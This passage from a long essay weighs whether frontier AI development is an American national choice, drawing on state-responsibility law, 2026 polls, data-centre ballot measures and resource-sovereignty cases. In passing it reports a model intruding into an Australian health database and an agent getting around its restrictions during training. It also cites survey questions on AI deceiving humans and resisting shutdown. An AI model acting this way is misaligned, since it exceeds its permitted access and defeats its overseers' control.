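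Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The Commission drew on the case about the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized on 4 November 1979, taking the staff hostage. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that Ayatollah Khomeini's congratulations to the militants did not make the seizure an act of Iran, although Iran had breached its own duty to protect the embassy. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the deposed Shah and his property. The court held that the occupation was an act of the Iranian state from then on.

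The White House's statement about America and the technological frontier is closer to Khomeini's congratulations than to his decree. Under the Commission's commentary, verbal approval is not adoption. But suppose Australia had asked Washington to stop the OpenAI model that got into its health database, and Trump had replied that the model would keep running until Canberra dropped its rules for American technology companies. The intrusion would then be hard to distinguish from an American operation against Australia.

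### The dilemma

A government that defends AI development as the nation's sovereign choice will want the company, not the state, to be responsible when a model does harm abroad, but the Articles make it difficult to take both positions.

If the government adopts the companies' conduct, it can tell the Australian minister that he is objecting to an American decision. But the intrusion into an Australian database then also becomes an act of the United States. If it broke international law, Australia can demand that the United States end it, prevent a repetition and repair the damage. The people's right to choose would not excuse the breach, because it is not among the six excuses the Articles list (consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity). If the government instead treats the conduct as private, it avoids attribution but can no longer present the training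 runs as something the nation did. China's government, which directs its companies more closely, would have more trouble calling their conduct private.

Adopting a company's conduct may bring the state less responsibility than this suggests. States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer system without damaging it breaks any rule, and Britain denies that there is a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. A state may also adopt only part of what a company does, because Article 11 applies only "to the extent" of the adoption. Washington could try to claim the new medicines and leave out the accidents, but that would be hard when the accident is part of the conduct it has claimed, as when an agent gets around its restrictions during a training run that the state has adopted.

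Adoption would make the conduct an act of the state, as the junta's oil sale was, but not yet an act of the people. The defender would still have to connect the American state's decision to the American people.

A defender who treats the companies' conduct as private may still be able to argue that the people chose it, because attribution helps to settle which state must answer for a wrong, whereas the authorship premise is about who chose the course. A people could vote in a referendum to let companies build frontier AI, and the companies' accidents would still not be acts of the state. The dilemma is therefore not a contradiction, but it is a problem for a defender who has no referendum or statute and can cite only the executive's support. If that support is too weak to make the companies' conduct the state's, the defender needs some other reason to think it makes the conduct the people's.

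### Owning only the permission

A careful government could take a middle position, accepting that the decision to permit private AI development is its own but attributing what the companies then do to the companies themselves. States often make this distinction. Germany, for example, is responsible for having no general speed limit on its motorways, but not for every crash on them.

This position is coherent and probably the best one open to Washington, but it supports a smaller claim, that Americans, through their president, chose to let companies decide. That would be a relevant answer if the Australian minister demanded that the United States close its AI laboratories. It would not make the release of GPT-6 Astra an American decision, just as repealing Prohibition did not make a distillery's recipe an American decision.

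The permission is also an act of the state, which owes other countries some care in granting it. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Canada did not own the smelter, but it was responsible for making sure that the smelter's operation complied with this rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice stated the broader rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

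A state can meet this duty by taking reasonable precautions, even if they fail. The International Law Commission listed such precautions in a second set of articles from 2001, on preventing harm from hazardous activities. The state should require authorisation before the activity starts, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, and warn and consult the countries the activity is likely to affect. These articles deal with harm through physical consequences, so it is debatable whether they apply to an intrusion into a database, but they are still a reasonable guide to the care a state should take.

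The United States does little on this list. Developers do not need a federal agency's authorisation for a training run. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that American and Chinese officials discussed in September an emergency mechanism for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet operating in mid-November.

Washington could cite the accord as a precaution, though it is a weak one. But the text the president signed refers to the need to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so his government can hardly tell Australia that it could not have foreseen such a thing.

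### Whether the president speaks for the people

Under international law, a president can speak for the United States. If Trump adopted a company's conduct, other governments could treat it as American whatever Congress thought. Khomeini held no elected office when he issued his decree, but it was enough to make Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the US embassy. A state can therefore become responsible for an act its people never approved, so state responsibility alone doesn't establish the authorship premise.

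American constitutional law is more helpful here. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will.

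Jackson was writing about legal power, but his scheme also helps to show whose policy something is. Congress funds the military's AI contracts, so it is fair to call them the policy of both branches. Congress has been silent about most of the administration's other support for the companies. On preemption, the president's Executive Order 14365 went against the Senate's 99–1 vote. The president's backing is therefore the strongest evidence of a national decision when the government buys from the companies, and the weakest when it stops the states from regulating them. But the defender has more need of evidence on preemption, because it bears directly on whether Americans chose to leave the companies free.

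He can reply that the president and vice president are the only officials the whole country elects. Voters could read in the 2024 Republican platform that the party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Voters can also undo such policies by electing someone else. Chesterman gives the example of export controls that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 on the weights of some advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

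This is the best evidence the executive can offer, and it meets part of the minimum for an act of a people, since the policy was public and voters could reverse it. But by Cordelli's test, the mandate covers only what voters understood at the time. It is reasonable to say that voters in November 2024 approved fewer federal rules for AI, but a stretch to say that they approved training a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Two years later the same electorate gave the other party majorities in Congress, so a defender who relies on elections must account for that result too.

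Public disagreement would not by itself make the president's policy illegitimate. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and a government may do unpopular things for good reasons. If Congress passed an unpopular law permitting frontier AI, the defender could still say that the people had decided through their institutions. He cannot say this about most of the president's backing, because it isn't based on a statute. He has to infer the people's choice from the president's support, and that inference gets weaker the more Americans disagree with the president about AI.

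## What polls and ballots say the public wants

In autumn 2026 most Americans disagreed with the president about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Of these, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 25% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

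Even among Republicans, 54% said "too quickly", against 76% of Democrats. The interviews ended on the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a month of bad news may have raised the figures. It probably didn't raise them much, because the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* describes a June Pew Research Center study in which about two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast.

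### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Of these, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too little".

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough about AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In May a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address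 AI regulation. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% promoting innovation.

These are large majorities, but the questions were about regulation in general. Quinnipiac asked about regulating "the use of AI", which might make people think of fake videos or software that screens job applicants. Someone who wants rules for both may have no opinion about training runs. AP-NORC's question about pace comes closer to the authorship premise, because the companies decide the speed of development and the sovereignty defence protects that decision.

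In the Fox poll, slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). A defender could cite this, but voters could choose both, and "responsibility" can mean a duty to behave well as easily as a right to decide. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in its latest survey with Bentley University, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least to some extent to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

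### Worried users

Many people who use AI think it is regulated too little, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to amount to endorsing its development. In the Annenberg sample, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Because those figures add up to 132%, at least 32% of the sample must have belonged to both groups. About a third of Americans or more are therefore in roughly the position of Maria, the hypothetical subscriber who would buy a chatbot whatever she thought of the risk.

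Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally than on their own. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. This relative optimism about themselves did not extend to AI as a whole, since 55% expected it to do more harm than good in daily life.

A national decision about frontier AI would affect the whole country, so the answers about society are the relevant ones, even if they are less well informed. The personal answers are arguably more reliable, because people know their own job better than they know the labour market. Americans have long told Gallup that crime is rising nationally while being less worried about their own neighbourhood. Alarming news probably explains part of that difference, and it may also explain some of the pessimism about AI.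 But nobody can learn how likely a catastrophe is from a good experience with a chatbot.

### How the wording changes the answer

Three of these polls asked whether AI does more harm than good, and gave respondents different options.

| Pollster | What the question was about | More harm, or negative | Equal | More good, or positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Respondents' daily lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
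| Gallup | Society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The United States over ten years | 42% | 32% | 17% |

Quinnipiac's figures could support the claim that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, while Gallup's could support the claim that most do not. The questions differed in both subject and answer options, so the table cannot show how much the middle option affected the results. In all three polls, however, pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists.

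The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules for advanced AI, tested the effect of the alternatives directly. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters whom it surveyed online on 10 and 11 June. They came from opt-in panels, meaning that they had signed up to answer surveys, which makes them a less reliable sample than AP-NORC's. The institute made them choose between pairs of policies:

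- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
- The ban, which would last until research had proved such systems safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The voters as a group therefore ranked standards above a ban and a ban above no rules. A consistent ranking was not guaranteed, because majorities can prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The result suggests that a majority would choose mandatory standards over either alternative in a straight vote. The wording of the questions probably increased support for standards. The description of standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the description of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An industry sponsor might have mentioned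 delays to new medicines instead.

The institute's question about data centres shows how much the alternative matters. A ban on local data centres, worded the same way both times, had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no special rules for AI, and 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, including job protections.

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. According to the resulting report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. More than a third must have supported both. That is reasonable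 if they would have accepted either, but it means that support for a pause doesn't show a preference for a pause over regulation. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between standards and a ban, only about a fifth chose the ban.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about the abilities of current AI. Among high scorers, 71% rejected developing expert-level AI under present conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. This counts against the idea that people are cautious only because they know little about AI. But the test included whether AI can already deceive humans and resist being shut down, so high scores partly reflected knowledge of alarming facts. Tech workers and daily AI users were more open than average to unrestricted development.

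After losing his primary, Alex Bores launched an organisation that commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of them thought AI was moving too fast. Voters from both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few voters were likely to prefer the billionaires, so the second result is less informative than the first.

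The best survey result for a defender comes from a 2024 survey reported by ITIF (2024), which asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let countries such as China take the lead. Staying at the frontier won by 43% to 35%. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that generally favours light regulation, and its question tied responsible development to its most unpopular consequence. Still, rivalry with China is the consideration governments most often cite, and the AP-NORC poll's question on pace left it out. Some of the 64% might accept the pace if they thought China would otherwise win. But even with ITIF's wording and before the incidents of 2026, fewer than half chose to stay at the frontier.

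### Opinions formed on the spot

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which pollsters call agreement bias. The Pew Research Center once asked Americans whether military strength was the best way to ensure peace, and 55% agreed. When it offered diplomacy as an alternative, only 33% chose military strength. Agreement bias may also have inflated the AI Policy Institute's highest figures. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of its three statements about keeping AI under control, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support for oversight was lower, between 62% and 78%, when voters had to choose between two approaches. The statements and the choices covered different policies, so agreement bias is a plausible but unproven explanation of the difference.

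People also give opinions on things they have never thought about. In the late 1970s George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people answer from whatever considerations come to mind at the time, which can depend on last night's news, rather than from finished opinions.

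Many respondents probably formed their view of AI's pace in this way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. But simple guessing can't explain the AP-NORC result. Suppose some respondents had no view and picked one of the three answers at random, in equal numbers. Only 8% of the sample chose "too slowly", so at most 8% guessed each answer, or 24% altogether. Removing that many guesses still leaves 56% of the whole sample who meant "too quickly".

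Zaller's point is harder to answer, because when the news leans one way, the opinions people form on the spot all lean that way too. A general unease about technology companies could produce the 64% even if no one had considered how fast frontier AI should advance. This is a good reason not to treat polls as decisions, and List and Pettit's requirement of a procedure is another.

### Opinion in other countries

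Americans are among the publics more worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Australia and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Trust in their own government to regulate AI well was also unusually low among Americans, at 44%, compared with 89% among Indians.

The Australian minister and the American public may therefore have similar worries. The minister's voters and most Americans seem to want something similar, although the sovereignty defence treats a complaint from Australia as one people trying to overrule the wishes of another.

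Public opinion looks much more favourable in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey discussed in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. If polls could establish that a people had endorsed frontier AI, the Chinese case would be much stronger than the American one. But Ipsos surveys China online and warns that its respondents there are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The question was also about products, not the pace of development. Chinese respondents also have good reasons to be careful about criticising anything their government promotes. On Stilz's account only free affirmation counts, so approval is weak evidence of endorsement when respondents could not safely express disapproval.

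### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026 some Americans voted directly on a part of the AI industry. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures about data centres, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI models. The measures were in ten states, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Other outlets published slightly different totals, mostly because they counted before all the results were in or classified the measures differently.

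Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. These included five complete bans, twelve partial bans, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industrial use. Nine of the 40 results were not binding.

Many of the limits applied only to large data centres. According to the National Law Review (2026), the most common kind, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand of about 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the enormous ones that AI companies want. In Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, a ban on data centres above that size passed with about 79% of the vote and blocked a $2 billion Amazon project. A measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres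 that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

These local victories were decisive, but few Americans took part in the votes. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts about 266,000 votes on such measures, 77% of them for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in a midterm, so at most about one in 400 took part in a vote on a data centre. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and most of the places that voted were ones where people had organised against a project.

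### Power bills and a say

WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohioans were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, so it would be a mistake to read the 40 results as votes against catastrophic risk. Of the opponents of local data centres polled by Quinnipiac, 72% chose electricity costs as a reason and 64% chose water use. The only other reason on Quinnipiac's list was noise, so nobody could choose the dangers of AI.

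Distrust of AI was a motive for a minority of people who opposed data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. People answered in their own words, and environmental harm came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI or its industry in 13% and utility bills in 10%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Fear of AI may turn people against the buildings, or a dispute about a building may turn them against AI.

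A local ban has little effect on how fast frontier AI develops. WVXU reports that Ohio projects already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead, and a company that cannot build in Sunbury can build in another state or country. A 25-megawatt limit in a small city would have been an odd choice for a voter whose main aim was to prevent a catastrophe.

The votes are better evidence that people want a say. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures. Under two of the successful measures, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments above certain sizes, and Janesville, Wisconsin, requires it for a proposed data centre if the cost exceeds $450 million. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* quotes Trey Dockendorf, who helped organise the campaign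 in Sunbury, as saying the ban gave residents "more of a say" over their community's future.

The one defeat does not fit this reading well. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure that would have required the local government to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, including data centres. They turned down a greater say in those decisions, but one small town is weak evidence against the other 40 results.

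Alaska Native News also describes how a measure got on the ballot in Upper Sandusky, Ohio. Residents handed in 301 signatures, and officials accepted 192. The organisers thought they needed 155, but the city's charter required 212. They went out again hours before the deadline and ended up with 229, and more than 76% of voters then backed the limit.

That campaign meets the minimum for an act of a people, on a small scale. Residents accepted the procedure, could argue openly, voted on the decision itself, and can vote again. The people of Upper Sandusky could truthfully tell an outsider that limiting data centres was their own choice.

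The absence of a vote on training runs is no sign that Americans are content with them. A town has power over its own land but not over what a company in San Francisco trains, and Americans cannot collect signatures for a national initiative or referendum against a frontier model. A defender therefore cannot infer from local votes that Americans would have stopped training runs if they disliked them.

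### The midterms and the weight of AI

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress from the party in power in the national elections, and that voters' opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Super PAC money from the AI industry did little to help the candidates it backed. The results could be read as a rejection of Trump's AI policy, and the exit polls seem to support that reading. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

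Other pollsters found almost the opposite. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. It also cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan calling AI "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes.

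These results are compatible because NBC let voters call any number of issues a major factor, while the Times and Siena made them pick one. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, about nine in ten voters considered government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. By comparison, 56% is low. A voter who worries most about grocery prices can sincerely call AI a major factor too, but will still choose a candidate based on grocery prices if the candidates disagree about both.

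AI therefore has low salience, meaning it carries little weight when people decide how to vote, but that doesn't mean they like what the companies are doing. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. Because these questions pair "AI and data centres", we can't tell whether a respondent was, say, angry about an electricity bill or afraid of a rogue model.

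Survey researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But this pattern can't establish that AI decided the election. CBS News (2026) treats the Democrats' win as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by frustration about the economy.

If AI mattered too little to voters for the 2026 result to be a mandate against the AI companies, it also mattered too little for Trump's 2024 victory to be a mandate for them. Defenders of the sovereignty argument need the 2024 mandate more than critics need the 2026 one, because the defence depends on the authorship premise, that the people made a choice, and critics only have to doubt it.

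### How a party can win with unpopular policies

Even if every voter cared about AI, an election might not reveal their views on it, because voters choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies. Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist, objected to such bundles in 1902 and wanted to replace permanent parties with temporary groups that each pursued a single aim. In 1976 Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named a voting paradox after him.

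Suppose parties X and Y disagree about the economy, immigration and AI. Party X wants to leave AI companies free, and party Y wants to limit them. Every voter weighs the three issues equally and votes for the party she agrees with on more of them.

| Group | Share of voters | Economy | Immigration | AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| B | 20% | X | Y | X | X |
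| C | 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| D | 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Support for X | | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Party X wins with 60% of the vote. But on AI, only groups B and C agree with it, and together they make up 40% of voters. On the economy and on immigration, a different pair of groups agrees with X, and each pair also makes up 40% of voters. So X wins a majority even though 60% of voters oppose its position on each issue.

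The numbers are illustrative, and real voters don't weigh all issues equally. Unequal weights can make the gap even larger. If everyone votes only on the economy, a party whose economic policy 60% of them prefer wins even if every voter opposes its AI policy. AI's low salience makes this kind of result more likely, since parties lose few votes by ignoring what people think about it.

The paradox proves only that such a result is possible, but there are some signs in the polls that something similar happened in 2024. Over half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, and 77% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. These Republicans resemble group A if they voted for Trump because of the economy or immigration. But they may have formed their views on AI only after 2024, in which case they can hardly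 have given him a mandate on it either way.

The Democrats face the same difficulty. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who campaigned for a federal moratorium on data centres. Many of their voters may have wanted cheaper groceries and only tolerated the moratorium. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised some of the Democratic campaigns, told the *Newsweek* discussion he was wary of treating opposition to data centres as a national mandate.

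A government that wins as party X did is still legitimate, and if it passes an AI law through Congress, the defender can cite that law. The paradox is a problem only for someone who has no such law and tries to infer the people's view of AI from their choice of president.

### An unpopular pace and no settled alternative

The polls are good evidence against the claim that Americans have endorsed the present pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC survey, 33% of people thought the pace was right or wanted it to be faster. The 2026 surveys worded their questions differently, but none found a majority that was content, and the worry crosses party lines.

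On Simmons's account people can consent to what they dislike, so a defender could reply that Americans may have consented to this pace. That would be a good reply if anyone could point to an act of consent. Without one, the defender has to infer consent from silence, prosperity or an election result, and even on Davis's looser account, better evidence of what people want can defeat that inference. A poll in which 64% object is fairly strong evidence of this kind, even if many of them had not thought about the question before being polled.

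The polls are much weaker evidence of what Americans would choose instead. Mandatory standards are the most popular option so far, but most of the evidence for that comes from one advocacy group's online panel, and "standards" could mean anything from publishing a safety plan to asking a regulator for permission to train. Few of the questions mentioned trade-offs. Someone who wants AI to slow down may change her mind if that means losing a pay rise or letting China take the lead, as the ITIF result suggests.

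Americans also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on regulation. Yet in the Pew study, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies' ability to develop it responsibly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job.

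Americans are also divided about whether to involve other countries in regulating AI, a question on which the sovereignty defence needs them to agree. When the Fox pollsters asked whether the United States should coordinate with other nations on regulating AI or act independently, 51% chose to coordinate and 49% chose to act alone, a difference within the three-point margin of error. The Australian minister could therefore conclude only that about half of Americans want his country to stay out of the matter.

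## How a people's consent has been judged for oil, disputed territory and nuclear power

Polls and elections leave it unclear what Americans have agreed to on AI, but people have argued over similar evidence in other fields. Dictators sell oil in their nations' names, the European Union has made trade agreements covering a territory whose people had not accepted them, and several governments have put nuclear reactors to a national vote. Each of these fields has required a way to tell a people's choice from the choice of its rulers or of companies, and some of the resulting tests are stricter than any in the American debate about AI.

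### Who may sell a country's oil

The philosopher Leif Wenar starts from the second paragraph of Article 1 of the human rights covenants, which lets peoples dispose of their own natural wealth. In his book *Blood Oil* (2015) he calls the underlying principle popular resource sovereignty. A country's people has the right to its land and resources, and with it the final authority over what happens to them. According to Gochberg (2017), in a review of *Blood Oil*, Wenar thinks that a state managing the resources respects this principle only under four conditions:

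1. Citizens can get reliable information about how the state manages the resources.
2. Nobody forces them to authorise that management.
3. They can deliberate about it freely.
4. They can dissent without extreme cost.

Wenar's clearest example of failed consent is Equatorial Guinea, which Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979. Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, described a country with the fourth-highest average income in the world, where most citizens lived on less than a dollar a day, the government banned newspapers without explanation, and the president had just bought a sixth private jet. A ruler in Obiang's position will say that the people accepted the oil sales by not objecting. Wenar replies that silence can authorise a sale only if the owners can find out about it, can stop it without severe consequences, and are free from extreme manipulation by the seller.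 He takes the second condition from Simmons's boardroom example.

Wenar applies two rules of commercial law to oil companies. A thief cannot pass on ownership of a stolen watch, and someone who buys a watch from a man with several more inside his coat cannot claim to have bought it in good faith. Wenar says buyers should suspect oil only from countries that get the worst score for either political rights or civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates both from 1 to 7. Even by this lenient standard, he calculated that more than one barrel in eight of American oil imports was stolen. He proposes that if China bought $3 billion of oil from such a regime, the United States should collect $3 billion in tariffs on Chinese goods and hold the money in trust for the people whose oil it was.

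Much of Wenar's account helps a defender of private AI development. He says his standard is permissive and forbids only flagrant injustice. Citizens need not follow what happens to their oil, any more than most shareholders follow their company's affairs, so long as they can find out and can influence decisions if they choose to. Private ownership is also acceptable if a valid law transferred the resource into private hands. The United States easily passes this test. A defender could therefore say that Americans can read about, argue about and protest against frontier AI, and that by Wenar's standard their failure to stop it authorises it.

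But Wenar offers his conditions as the minimum for a people to be *able* to authorise a sale, so the fact that the United States meets them doesn't show that Americans have authorised anything. To show that Americans did authorise the sale of their offshore oil, he points out that the Reagan administration leased drilling rights at public auctions from 1982, after a fierce debate in Congress about the policy, and paid the proceeds into the public purse. He contrasts this with an imaginary Reagan who sells the oil to Shell in secret and keeps the money. Frontier AI has had neither a comparable secret sale nor comparable public auctions.

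Wenar also argues that someone who sells another person's property without permission cannot defend the sale by showing that it was in the owner's interest, unless the owner is incompetent. By the same reasoning, cheap software and new medicines would not replace a people's consent to frontier AI.

### Objections to Wenar

Wenar calls the principle settled international law, but Gochberg questions how much agreement lies behind it, since governments that accept the same words may understand them differently. Gochberg also doubts that all democratic systems are equally good at turning citizens' preferences about resources into decisions. People can have every freedom on Wenar's list and still lack a working way of combining their views, as the AI bills in Congress illustrate.

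Petra Gümplová (2018), in *Popular sovereignty over natural resources*, accepts that the principle is useful against corrupt regimes but thinks it gives peoples too much. She denies that a people has a full and unlimited property right to its resources. She also argues that the borders of existing states cannot be the only frame for such claims, and that civil and political rights are too narrow a test of who may legitimately control resources. She would use human rights as a whole, including social and economic rights. If she is right, a people could authorise something by an impeccable procedure and still exceed its rights. Her objection concerns the scope premise more than the authorship premise, but it means that outsiders would still have grounds to object to frontier AI even if Americans clearly voted for it.

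The political theorist Valentina Gentile worries in *Clean Trade, Anti-Paternalism and Resources' Entitlement* (2017) that Wenar's test of consent is really a test of liberalism. Her example is Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, whose government held that the nation's resources belonged to the population and that it could revoke private ownership in the people's name. Wenar rated Venezuelans as only partly free and wanted trade policy to encourage more accountability there. Gentile thinks Chávez's Venezuela was a "decent" society in Rawls's sense, which liberal peoples should tolerate as it was. Even if she is wrong about Venezuela, outsiders who judge another people's choices do run this risk. If only a liberal democracy could pass a test of consent to AI, the test would rule out Chinese consent whatever the evidence from China.

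Gentile also asks why the whole national population should own the resources. In Brazil, poor people in the cities may want the country to exploit the Amazon, while the indigenous peoples who live there want to control their own region. Wenar's principle gives no obvious way to decide between them. Kouris (2023), in *Sovereignty over natural resources*, defends popular ownership by arguing that this way of allocating resource rights maximises well-being. That argument may justify popular ownership in general, but it makes a people's authority depend on its good effects. A defender of privately built AI would then have to show good effects as well as a choice by the people.

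### The Ogoni and the Nigerian state

The question of which people owns a resource reached an international body in the case of the Ogoni, who live in the oil-producing Niger Delta. In March 1996 a Nigerian and an American human rights organisation complained on their behalf to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the African Charter. Through the state oil company, Nigeria's military government owned most of an oil consortium with Shell. According to the complaint, as set out in the Commission's decision, *Social and Economic Rights Action Center (SERAC)* (2001), the consortium had dumped toxic waste and let avoidable spills pollute soil and water near villages. The organisations also alleged that the government had withheld information about the dangers, kept scientists out and excluded the Ogoni from decisions about their land, and that when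 the Ogoni protested, soldiers burned villages and shot people as they fled.

The Ogoni had made it clear that they did not consent. Smis and Bello (2021), in *Social and Economic Rights Action Centre (SERAC)*, recount that several chiefs petitioned the military governor in 1970 and received no answer. Ogoni elders later drew up a bill of rights demanding control of their own political affairs and economic resources, direct representation in national institutions, and protection of their environment.

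In October 2001 the Commission found that Nigeria had violated seven articles of the Charter, including Article 21, which gives all peoples the right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources and says that they must never lose it. According to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, the government violated the Ogoni's right through its own part in destroying their land. The Commission held that a government must protect people's rights against private parties, through legislation and effective remedies, and that Nigeria had instead allowed the companies to do great damage. It therefore did not have to treat every oil spill as an act of the state.

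The evidence was unusually one-sided because the only written response came from the civilian government that had taken over in 1999, which admitted the core of the complaint. The Commission therefore accepted the allegations as uncontested, so its decision is a better guide to the law than to how it would weigh a real dispute about consent. The Commission can only make recommendations, and Smis and Bello found that twenty years later Nigeria had done very little to carry them out.

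The decision still makes it harder for a government to answer every complaint by saying that the nation has chosen. Wenar writes that in international law "a people" means all the citizens of a country, but the Commission treated the Ogoni as a people with rights against the state that claimed to represent them, even though many other Nigerians may have wanted the oil money. No American group is in quite the same position with frontier AI, because the risk of a catastrophe is not confined to one group's land. But if outvoted citizens can keep a claim against their own government after a national decision, it is hard to see why such a decision alone should end the claims of people abroad, who had no vote.

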